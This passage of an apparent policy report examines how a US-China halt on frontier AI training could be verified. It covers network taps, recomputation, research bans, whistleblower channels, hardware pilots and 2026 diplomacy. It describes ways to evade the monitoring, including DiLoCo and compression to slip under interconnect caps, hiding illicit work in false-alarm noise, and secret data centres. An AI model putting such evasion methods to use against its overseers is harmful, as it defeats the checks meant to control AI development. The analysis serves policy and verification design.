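This reasoning works only if the honest failure rate is low and stable. Commenters on Cankaya's paper pointed out that the rate may be neither low nor stable when AI "inspector agents" judge what people are using a model for. If the rate of false alarms varied between 0.5% and 1.5%, a cheat could hide a percentage point of illicit work in the variation. The verifier might also learn to ignore real alarms after repeated false ones. This is a strong objection to using the system to enforce vague rules about forbidden uses. It matters less for a halt, because whether a site is running an approved model has a definite answer.

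The two governments would need to agree beforehand on what happens after a failure. Otherwise the prover could refuse further access just when it looked guilty, or the verifier could use a software fault as an excuse to demand the source code. Baker and colleagues propose escalating steps that would reveal secrets only gradually. A permanent commission of experts, like those in arms control, could handle the first questions. If more intrusive checks became necessary, the tests could release more than a yes or no, such as which part of a declaration looks wrong. Some of the prover's own employees could then examine the data, and the verifier's staff would read the code only in an extreme case. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends something similar for monitoring AI companies, with automated checks that protect privacy by default and people reviewing material only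 when necessary.

The verifier may also need to know who was responsible for a violation. A company might break the rules without its government's knowledge, or a customer might do so without the company's. Baker and colleagues would require cloud providers and host governments to report any violations they find. A government would look innocent if it promptly reported a violation by one of its companies, and complicit if it stayed silent about an obvious one.

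The verifier can abuse faults as well. Its cluster could deliberately give a wrong result to block an answer, and whether the answer appears would reveal one bit of secret information. Cankaya therefore proposes a limit on faults, with an investigation if the verifier's equipment exceeds it.

### Espionage and surveillance

Leaks to the verifier are more dangerous than leaks to the prover. A secret training project has to move a lot of data to be useful, so a few bits leaked to the prover don't matter. But the evaluation environment holds model weights and customer data next to a computer that a rival government programmed, and Cankaya thinks leaking even a few bits from there could be consequential. That environment might hold only three racks, so the prover could guard it far more strictly than a whole data centre. Cankaya also suggests inspection teams of people from different backgrounds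 who watch each other, because an inspector may be easier to corrupt than a splitter.

Some information would leak even if everything worked. The number of hashes reveals roughly how busy a site is, which could matter at a military data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* advises governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors see less of it. It also suggests research into data centres in shipping containers, which armies could move to secret locations while monitoring continued.

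Ordinary users may be in more danger from their own government than from the foreign verifier. The design hides their conversations from the verifier but requires the operator to archive all of them, perhaps for a year or more. Police or intelligence agencies could demand access to the archive, and hackers would have a strong reason to break in. Cankaya wants the evidence kept so that better software can re-examine it later, which would help catch cheats but increase the risk to privacy.

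The evaluation environment raises a similar concern because it can run almost any program. A test that looks for unapproved models could be changed to look for political dissent. Cankaya proposes that the evaluation computers run only code that both governments have signed. This would prevent either government from adding such a test alone, but the two could still agree to add one.

A halt agreement could reduce these risks by setting a date for deleting the archive, publishing the approved tests and limiting their output to whether each record passed. It could also ban tests that judge the content of conversations. With that ban, inspectors could no longer notice someone using an approved model for forbidden AI research, but they could still check which model produced each answer.

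## Can limits on AI research be verified, and what can people inside report?

Checking which model produced each answer doesn't stop people, or the models themselves, from looking for ways to train the next model with less compute. Better algorithms would allow more capable models to be trained within a fixed compute limit, so MIRI's draft agreement would also restrict the research behind them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, examines how governments could enforce such restrictions.

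Much of this research needs very little hardware. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP of total computation. Eight H100s running at half speed could do that much computation in three days. The draft agreement allows groups of 16 unmonitored chips and requires no report below 10²² FLOP, so someone could repeat such experiments without breaking any compute rule.

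Researchers eventually need bigger clusters to find out which ideas still work in large models, and bigger clusters are easier to detect. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute would slow researchers down.

### What the draft would restrict

Scher and colleagues would restrict work on training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop. They would also restrict research that makes the agreement harder to check, such as ways to train across scattered sites, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A data centre with more efficient chips draws less power, so it is easier to hide. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

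A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "banned" work. Governments would have to prevent banned research on their territory and could not fund, teach, publish or host it. These rules would cover a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government would also need an agency to explain the rules, punish violations and receive reports from people who had made a forbidden discovery by accident.

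If the two governments agreed to a challenge inspection, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 inspections a year. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search anyone leaving. That would make it hard to remove a large cluster, but a research team could delete its files in minutes.

### The traces that research leaves

Research leaves other evidence, including code, experiment logs, notes, specialist hiring and chip rentals. A new algorithm may later appear in a declared training run, or a model may improve more than its declared training can explain.

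Scher lists 28 ways to find such evidence or prevent the research. Eight target secret projects, 12 apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five apply to declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. He ranked them informally and did not test them. The table describes how well some would work against a government that conceals its work.

| Method | What it can find | Against a concealing state |
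|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | The existence of a secret project | The best options, but few people may know |
| Search warrants | Notes, code and experiment logs | Inspectors must already suspect a place and get in |
| Sting operations | People willing to join a secret project or rent it chips | Little use if the state relies on its own staff and chips |
| AI review of company code | Forbidden experiments at known companies | Misses work on other computers |
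| Review of declared training | Algorithms that someone developed in secret | Keeps them off declared chips only |
| Monitoring of AI queries | Models doing forbidden research | Misses hidden chips, and users can disguise requests |
| Tests of new models | Unexplained gains in ability | Useless if the state keeps the model secret |
| Signed statements from staff | Violations that employees refuse to cover up | Very weak, since staff may lie under orders |

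Reviewing declared training makes secret research harder to exploit. A secret laboratory with a few dozen chips might discover a better algorithm but lack the compute to take advantage of it. If inspectors check every declared run for unfamiliar methods, the laboratory can't use the largest data centres without exposing its discovery, so it would need a large hidden data centre as well.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because they could run both the experiments and the AI systems that design them. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against secret projects, and automated reviews of code and queries to work best at declared organisations. He is unsure how easy the restrictions would be to verify overall.

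A ban could still slow research that inspectors can't detect, because most researchers and investors would rather not break the law. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If algorithms had been improving threefold a year and progress slowed in proportion to effort, the next threefold gain would take 10 to 100 years. Progress might slow less than that, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. If it depended on the square root of effort, the same gain would take about three to ten years. A ban could therefore delay progress by years, but a fixed compute limit would still not work indefinitely.

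### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can reveal a hidden data centre, a false declaration or a plan to deceive inspectors. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from 1978 to 2020, chosen at random from public lists. At least 87% of the whistleblowers had moral reasons, and money played a part in 27% of cases. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four people received death threats. The sample contains only successful, well-known cases, so it can't show how many people kept quiet.

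Some of the findings are worrying for a halt. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their own organisation, which in a secret government project would alert the people hiding it. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years, and a developer could finish a forbidden training run in much less time.

Beri and Baker recommend rewards, legal protection, anonymous reporting and visas for foreign whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that secretly broke a halt might never pay a fine, so negotiators would need to set rewards another way. Scher and colleagues leave payments optional because governments may see them as bribes to defect. Their draft agreement offers asylum to whistleblowers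 and their families, cancels contracts that forbid disclosure, and treats retaliation as a violation.

Asylum helps only people who can get a message out and then leave, and a government can watch their communications and stop their relatives from leaving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends reporting channels that can withstand intense surveillance. For example, both countries could regularly send employees to an office secured by the other side. If every visit lasted the same amount of time, their employers would find it harder to tell who had reported something.

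The United States has more outlets for whistleblowers than China, including independent courts and newspapers. But a secret American project would probably be classified, and anyone who told Chinese officials about it could be prosecuted for espionage unless Congress changed the law. Secrecy doesn't prevent every disclosure, since three of the 30 cases concerned the National Security Agency. In China, where the Communist Party controls the courts and the press, a whistleblower would depend much more on foreign protection. The same reporting system would probably give Beijing more information about American companies than it gave Washington about Chinese ones.

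### Interviews, tracking and embedded evaluators

Interviews can expose conflicting accounts, or an engineer who can't explain their supposed job. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff. Scher and colleagues would let a researcher's home country oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would reveal their country's secrets in front of one of its officials. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes neutral locations and safety guarantees, which seem better.

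A government could still coach interviewees or keep inspectors away from the people who know most. In the United States, interviewees could also refuse to give answers that might incriminate them. In China, inspectors would have more reason to worry about coached answers than about refusals. Lie detectors would not solve either problem. The CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening.

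Inspectors might detect a secret project by tracking specialists, before anyone inside reports it. If 50 experts in large-scale training left their jobs within a few months and stopped publishing, inspectors could ask where they had gone. Scher and colleagues counted about 2,700 contributors to six leading models or model families and estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. Tracking that many people is feasible, but tracking the roughly 70,000 who attend major AI conferences would be far more intrusive.

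The draft provides for monitoring where specialists work. *Article IX* of the earlier version, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also provides for monitoring where they are. A government could evade either rule by giving people fake jobs or by training graduates who aren't monitored. American researchers often announce new jobs publicly, but compulsory tracking would face legal challenges. The Chinese government could probably compile fuller records, but foreign inspectors would be less able to check them.

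Tracking researchers could also identify those who need work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its biological weapons scientists became unemployed or underemployed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*. An international centre founded in 1994 gave former Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful jobs so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. A halt could leave AI researchers in a similar position, and paying them to do permitted work might prevent more violations than tracking them would.

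Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company every day, so they can see code, attend meetings and notice when a team disappears. Similarly, the United States has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, continuous access similar to an employee's. They would check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. He proposed this access for pacing, but it could also help verify a halt.

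Scher and colleagues would go further and place American and Chinese auditors in selected organisations in both countries. A company that welcomes evaluators it has chosen may still fear that a rival government's auditor will steal its methods. Evaluators also see only the places they can enter, so a government could move forbidden work to a military site while they observe a company that follows the rules. This risk exists in both countries, though American companies have more legal means to resist their government.

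### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a government can hide research involving thousands of people. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing and producing biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. American and Soviet negotiators had removed the verification measures from a British draft. The Soviet government then expanded its programme. The Issues in Science and Technology article *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants with civilian covers, including a supposed pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat.

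Western governments had suspicions, particularly after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but greatly underestimated the programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected. According to FAS, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992. Chas (2022) writes that details of the programme's full extent emerged only after these two defections.

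Secrecy inside the programme helps explain the delay. Staff heard different cover stories depending on their clearance. At Vector, an institute with 4,200 employees, only 30 were cleared to know about the work on offensive weapons. If each of them had a 1% chance of exposing the secret each year, at least one would probably have done so within a few years. The chance that all 30 would stay silent for the 14 years between the treaty taking effect and Pasechnik's defection would be about 1.5%. The real chance per person was probably much lower than 1%, because the state selected and watched its staff.

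Even the defectors knew only part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that Biopreparat's managers were not told about decisions at the highest level, and that the programme's official documents are still classified. In an earlier article, Zilinskas described the military part of the programme, which the defectors' accounts did not cover, as larger and more important.

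Exposing the violation didn't resolve it either. The United States and Britain confronted the Soviet government in 1990, and foreign experts began visiting sites in 1991. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russian negotiators later blocked access to the military laboratories. Under an AI agreement, a whistleblower could likewise give a government good reason to demand an inspection without ensuring that it took place.

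AI inspectors would have advantages that the biological treaty lacked. As War on the Rocks points out, a large training cluster is an industrial installation, so monitoring could expose it even if nobody inside reported it. Research on eight chips is much harder to detect because it can look like ordinary computing, just as weapons research could look like vaccine development. The Soviet case is therefore a better guide to hidden algorithm research than to hidden frontier training. AI also advances so quickly that a defector who came forward after two years, let alone 14, might be too late.

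### Objections to restricting research

Restrictions on research threaten scientific freedom. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government, and the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Scher warns that governments could use similar powers over AI to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

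Scher and colleagues reply that the ban should be narrow, and that superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more. They also cite a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid certain dangerous genetic experiments. Asilomar suggests that scientists may accept limits, but it involved far less surveillance. Their other arguments will persuade only people who think superintelligence is a serious near-term danger. Others could still support checks on company code and large experiments but reject any tracking of individuals.

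Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. A method for understanding how a model reasons might help engineers both correct dangerous behaviour and build a stronger model. The draft would let ambiguous work continue as controlled research. Scher suggests that laboratories register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication. Registration would make it harder to pass off a secret project as an honest mistake. But it would not enable reviewers to predict what an experiment will lead to, and cautious reviewers could delay the safety work that the halt is supposed to make time for. The two governments would need to agree on many examples before signing.

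The most serious objection is that AI systems may soon do most of the research, leaving few people to interview, track or encourage to report violations. Amodei wrote in September that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. A secret project might eventually need little more than chips and a stolen or downloaded model.

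Governments could keep such models off declared chips and monitor what the remaining models do. This would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring scientists. Scher also suggests limiting code to 5% of a new model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But no current test can establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and none of these rules would affect a capable model already running on hidden chips. Whistleblowers and interviews would be most useful if a halt began while secret projects still needed large human teams.

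## How much of this could be deployed today?

If the United States and China agreed to a halt this month, inspectors could soon count chips, install cameras and unplug cables, but they would have no proven device for finding out what a running chip was computing. Engineers have tried several such devices on small numbers of chips, but nobody seems to have published a test in which skilled attackers tried to defeat a complete system. *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, describes many of the approaches as "not yet ready to deploy at scale".

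### Checks that need only access

If countries let them in, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, as Scher and Thiergart conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start early too.

Unplugging the fast cables between racks is nearly as ready. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* allows a year for doing this securely and for capping the data rate. A technician can plug a cable back in, so cameras would have to cover the racks between visits.

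The bluntest option is to switch the chips off. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks governments would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns for a reliable agreement today. Inspectors can verify a shutdown by checking that the building draws almost no power, which reveals nothing about the models inside, but the data centre's customers lose their service.

### Methods shown on a small scale

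One of the clearest published tests is of limits on data traffic between servers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) used two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Inference traffic stayed below 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) once the model had loaded, even when it produced images or short videos, so the paper proposed 1 MB/s as the limit.

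They then tried to get around it with DiLoCo, in which each server trains its own copy of the model and the servers exchange changes only occasionally. Exchanging them every 500 steps cut the traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Sending 100 gigabytes at 1 MB/s would still take about 28 hours, whereas the ordinary run sent its 10 terabytes in little more than an hour.

A government could do better than this basic version. Clymer cites research in which models shared changes about every 2,000 steps with little loss, and other work that compressed the changes about a hundredfold. If both savings applied in full, the 100 gigabytes would shrink to 250 megabytes and take about four minutes to send. The changes to a frontier model would be far larger, but the experiment is weak evidence that the limit would stop a determined state.

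The prototype also relied on monitoring software that the prover installs on its own machines, so a state could tamper with it. And the limit may be too low for large racks, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 chips serving a big model could need 1.4 MB/s. They report that Amodo has separately built a limiter that uses network processors in each tray of servers.

Recomputation also works on a small scale: researchers have matched the outputs of openly available models under controlled conditions. Memory wipes are less advanced. Amodo Design has only extrapolated its figures for newer servers from smaller tests, and it had to correct its first published times because they left out part of a security requirement. A real wipe must also cover every disk and tray at once, or the prover could move data between them during the wipe.

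### Designs that nobody has built

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is the most detailed design for a complete system, but it is a working draft that Cankaya published to invite corrections. Nobody has combined its taps, stored records and guarded evaluation room into one system, or built the neutral data centre that the Oxford researchers propose.

Taps deep inside a data centre are also still at the design stage. Engineers do not yet know whether every optical link has enough light to spare for a splitter. Copper cables, which connect the chips within many racks, cannot be split passively, and Cankaya expects that preparing to manufacture taps for them would take at least a year. He notes that some groups of Google chips contain more than 9,000 processors. If taps were placed only between such groups, an entire frontier training run could take place inside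 one group without its traffic passing through a tap.

Scher and Thiergart describe another unbuilt device, a sealed enclosure holding an AI chip and a second processor that checks the chip's work. The device would destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

### Methods that need new chips

Some checks depend on hardware that manufacturers would have to design. These include chips that can prove their location even to a hostile government, chips that can only do inference, and network switches that copy a sample of their own traffic for inspectors.

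Existing chips can issue certificates, but a government could probably forge them. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions are also typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Chips with a stronger version would help verify a halt only after they had replaced much of the existing stock.

### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

Two companies are trying to build working systems from these parts. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Network taps record the rack's incoming and outgoing traffic, and a second set of computers reruns a sample using DiFR, which distinguishes rounding noise from a changed model. The company is also working on power analysis and on hashing the recorded traffic. It gives no figures for accuracy, failures or cost.

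*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, from the startup Lucid Computing, describes plans for a testbed of two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that uses its cluster for real work. The system is meant to verify where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded.

A small controller starts before each server, checks the software in its components and signs its power readings. The processors certify the loaded model, and a special network card limits the traffic. Another computer compares this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs and issues a receipt. The system stores traffic measurements but not the traffic's contents.

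The institute's security team will then attack it. The team plans to replace the memory chips that hold the servers' startup software, forge certificates, fake power readings, hide network traffic and physically tamper with the equipment. The team writes its test plan without showing Lucid, and both sides have agreed to publish failures as well as successes.

The project has 18 months. To pass, the system must estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%, and detect when someone moves a chip without permission or when traffic exceeds the agreed limit. Lucid Computing must also fix every serious vulnerability the attackers find. The company says the result will not be good enough for a treaty, because a frontier cluster has far more than 16 chips and the system cannot detect undeclared chips.

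Neither company had reported results from its pilot by August 2026, and no independent assessment of either appears to be public. Lucid's arrangement comes closest to an independent assessment because outsiders control the attacks, but Lucid chose the first claims to test. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call Amodo's limiter a success, but they don't report testing it themselves.

According to Lucid Computing, Amodo's survey of the field found significant progress on recomputation algorithms but much less on the measures needed to support them. Four areas were not on track: security for the computers that do the recomputation, reporting, proof that taps are correctly installed, and physical security. No one had begun testing recomputation against attacks. Both firms work in this industry and benefit if funders think there is work left to do, but the gaps are consistent with what researchers discussed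 at the May workshop.

Lucid Computing also offers researchers free use of a cabinet at a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they promise to publish their findings. Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* does not guarantee that the cabinet will contain AI chips, so for now the cabinet is better suited to testing power meters, cables and locks.

### How far short are the demonstrations?

The table compares what a halt would need with what engineers have demonstrated. The first three requirements are Clymer's stricter standards. He thinks any one of them would be enough.

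| | Required | Demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of recomputation** | Less than 0.01% of output unexplained | About 1% in prototypes; exact matches in controlled tests |
| **Computation accounted for** | More than 95% | No published result |
| **Speed of memory wipes** | Every few minutes | About 43 minutes for a GB200 tray without disks, more than 24 hours with them (both extrapolated) |
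| **Resistance to tampering** | Survives attack by a state that controls the building | No published attack test of a complete system |
| **Number of chips** | Hundreds of thousands at one site, millions in a country | Four in the bandwidth test; 16 in Lucid's pilot and one rack in Amodo's, without results |
| **Cost of network taps** | Less than 5% of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1% | Estimates only: under 0.01% at the boundary, roughly 0.5% to 2% inside |

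The accuracy row is the most encouraging, because better record-keeping may be enough to close the gap. The computation row is more worrying. Lucid could meet its target of 10% error and still be unable to show from power readings alone that declared work explains 95% of what the chips did, so it would have to combine those readings with other evidence.

The estimated cost looks manageable. For a site with 200,000 chips, Cankaya estimates that the materials for boundary taps would cost $885,000, even if traffic were 100 times heavier than he expects. He compares this with Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion. At that price per chip, a million chips would cost $46.5 billion, and taps on both storage and computing links would add between about $230 million and $930 million. These figures exclude buildings, guards and inspectors.

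### From one rack to a national fleet

Lucid Computing says scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem. It expects the hardest parts to be handling the number of devices and proving that technicians have installed each one correctly.

Data centres differ widely in their chips, cables and network layouts. Some keep storage traffic separate from computing traffic, while others send both through the same switches. A network tap that works in one data centre may miss a route in another, and a memory wipe must handle drivers and components that vary from server to server. Engineers would have to adapt and retest the system for each major layout.

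Someone also has to guard the equipment and replace it when it breaks. A million chips in racks of 72 would fill about 13,900 racks. If each rack had one monitoring device and 2% of the devices failed each year (an invented rate), technicians would replace about 280 a year, and each replacement would be a chance to install a doctored device. Both governments would need sealed stocks of spares and a way to inspect them. A broken tap on the only outside connection of a group of 256 chips would also soon be expensive, since Cankaya estimates that such a group can earn about $100,000 a day.

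Manufacturing could also cause delays. The optical switches that would let one tap sample many cables may be in short supply, and nobody has yet shown that factories could make secure taps quickly enough.

Inspectors may be scarcer than devices. Suppose a country has 100 large sites, each with four foreign inspectors on duty around the clock. Filling each post for a full week takes about five people, so the country would need about 2,000 inspectors, all trained well enough to recognise a misplaced cable or a suspicious server.

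Both governments would then have to test the system themselves. A report from one European institute might persuade American companies, but Chinese and American officials would each want their own experts to attack the same equipment. Each side would also have an incentive to hide some of the flaws it found so that it could exploit them later.

Finally, inspectors need a legal right to enter private data centres. IFP thinks a government may already be able to enforce limits on its own companies by threatening legal action. But that power does not give foreign inspectors a right of entry. Storing customers' records for later checks could also conflict with privacy law in some countries.

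### How long would it take?

Published estimates range from no time at all to several years, largely because they describe different things.

| Time | What would be ready | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Inspections and chip counts (Scher and Thiergart) | Countries grant access |
| Several months at best | Monitoring equipment outside the chips (Oxford researchers) | A focused effort solves the open design problems |
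| About a year | Unplugged cables and data caps, probably recomputation (Clymer) | Governments start early, and AI does not quickly find a way around the checks |
| 18 months | An attacked and repaired system on 16 chips (Lucid) | The prototypes work well enough to test |
| Less than two years, plus installation | A design for sealed enclosures that fit existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) | Engineers can make them resist tampering |
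| Several years | New security features across the chip stock (Oxford researchers) | Manufacturers cooperate and owners replace old chips |

The shortest estimate for monitoring equipment includes installation, yet Lucid has allowed 18 months to build and test a system on two servers. Lucid is a small company with few chips, and two governments in a hurry could run several such projects at once. But running projects in parallel would not shorten every step, because attackers need a finished system to attack and engineers then need time to repair it. A few months is a plausible time for installing simple devices, but it is much too short for finding out whether a hostile state can fool them.

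Scher and Thiergart's report dates from November 2024 and, as with the Oxford estimates, the enclosures are not necessarily closer to deployment two years later. They concluded more broadly that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be deployed.

### Can inspectors replace missing technology?

Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful, because they think greater physical access can often substitute for immature technology. For example, inspectors can use cameras and count chips instead of relying on chips that report their own location. Temporary access to a prover's code would help inspectors learn what its normal jobs look like on a power meter. Scher and Thiergart think that, with enough political will, governments could verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon.

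The argument is strongest for things an inspector can see, such as whether a chip is in its rack, whether a cable is connected and whether the power is on. But an inspector cannot see what a running server is computing. To find out, they would need the operator's code and perhaps the model's weights, the things governments would be least willing to show a rival.

Untested devices could do a poor job of filling this gap, and Clymer expected the existing prototypes to fail. If a government believes its monitors catch 90% of violations when they catch only 20%, it might allow large clusters to run that it would otherwise have kept switched off. A rival that had practised on a copy of the system would know the true figure. In the earlier example of two countries tempted to race alone, a 20% chance of detection was too low to deter cheating.

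Relying on a new monitoring device too soon is dangerous, but governments can install one before they rely on it. They could run the monitors alongside inspectors from the first day, collect data on faults, and relax the physical restrictions only after attackers from both countries had failed to defeat the monitors. Until then, sites with large clusters would have to stay disconnected or switched off, or accept inspectors who could see their secrets.

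This would make the early months of a halt hard on anyone who depends on inference. Immature technology also favours blunt rules. IFP warns that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments could not check anything more selective.

### People and money

Barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even by what IFP calls optimistic measures. The May workshop drew twice as many people, but they included specialists in related subjects such as cryptography and computer security. Amodo, Lucid and RAND were all hiring at the time.

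There seems to be no public total for spending on the field. If each of the 50 cost $400,000 a year including equipment (an invented figure), the total would be $20 million a year, about 0.2% of the cost of Colossus 1. Much of the support that *AViD Workshop 2026* lists is meant to help people get started, including quick research grants, a week-long hackathon and an incubator run by the funder Coefficient Giving.

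The cost of hardware is a serious obstacle for small teams. According to IFP, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes tens of millions. IFP therefore recommends a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists to set goals, share test hardware and pay for research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, would lead the consortium jointly with industry. IFP also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, but that would cover all of CAISI's work, not just the consortium.

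The consortium would offer prizes for well-defined problems, such as identifying a job from sensor readings. A larger contest would give each team a small cluster and have the teams sign mock agreements. Teams could win money by cheating without being caught or by proving that another team had cheated. Of the proposals, this contest would be the most useful for a halt, because it would produce the evidence now missing. It would still be limited to invited teams, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to attack a pilot data centre fitted with the complete system.

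IFP recommends programmes for earlier-stage research at the National Science Foundation and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's predecessor ran Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. IFP designed its plan for targeted pacing, but nearly all of the equipment would also work for verifying a halt.

Its last recommendation on verification is that American intelligence agencies start now to map where foreign rivals keep their chips and how they use them. If an agreement came before the verification technology was ready, the agencies would probably have to supply much of the evidence themselves.

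## Would the United States and China accept such checks?

Inspectors need a country's consent to enter its data centres, whereas intelligence agencies can watch a rival without permission. By early December 2026 neither the United States nor China had proposed a halt to frontier training or offered to open its data centres to the other. They had agreed only to discuss AI and to warn each other about serious incidents.

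### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks them among the summit's most important results. Officials held the first session in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

President Donald Trump then hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington from 23 to 25 September. They agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two leaders promised a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but made no major breakthroughs. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super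 Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which could confuse negotiators working from a draft like MIRI's, where the term has a much narrower meaning.

The incident channel is still mostly an idea. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning. Even a fully staffed channel would depend on governments choosing to report their own accidents.

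It is unclear whether the November talks took place. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the two sides had still not announced a date. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), dated 24 November, still described the talks as due that month. There seems to be no public record of a separate meeting of officials or of anything it produced.

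The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the next day Bessent described a more specific agreement, under which neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If China shares Bessent's understanding, the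 new agreement extends that principle to other major military actions.

None of these agreements limits training or gives anyone the right to inspect a data centre, so an army could keep a human in charge of every strike and still train a model of any size.

### What the governments say they want

Trump's public statements suggest he is unlikely to accept a halt. On the second day of the Washington summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards that same day, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports, so China probably agreed with Trump less than Trump suggested. In November, Trump accepted the idea of minimal guardrails but said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back.

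Bessent, who leads much of the diplomacy, sees the American lead as protection. In May he doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In November he called the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. A halt would preserve that lead at first, but it would stop American companies from extending it while China might keep working in secret. An official who thinks this way would need very good verification before agreeing to one.

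Chinese officials speak more warmly about safety but have not proposed limits on training either. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The most detailed Chinese agenda is in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. It proposes that the two countries define a "major risk", agree which incidents each must report and how quickly, and decide what happens if one fails to report. The last proposal matters most for verification, because a government can enforce a duty to report only if it can find out about incidents the other side conceals.

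*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* treats verification as a way to widen cooperation between the two countries. Four of its twelve authors, Song Yuxin, Lu Chuanying, Zhang Xueyu and Wang Dong, are Chinese specialists. Their participation does not commit Beijing to anything, but it shows that Chinese experts can work openly with Americans on the subject.

### What people in the industry want

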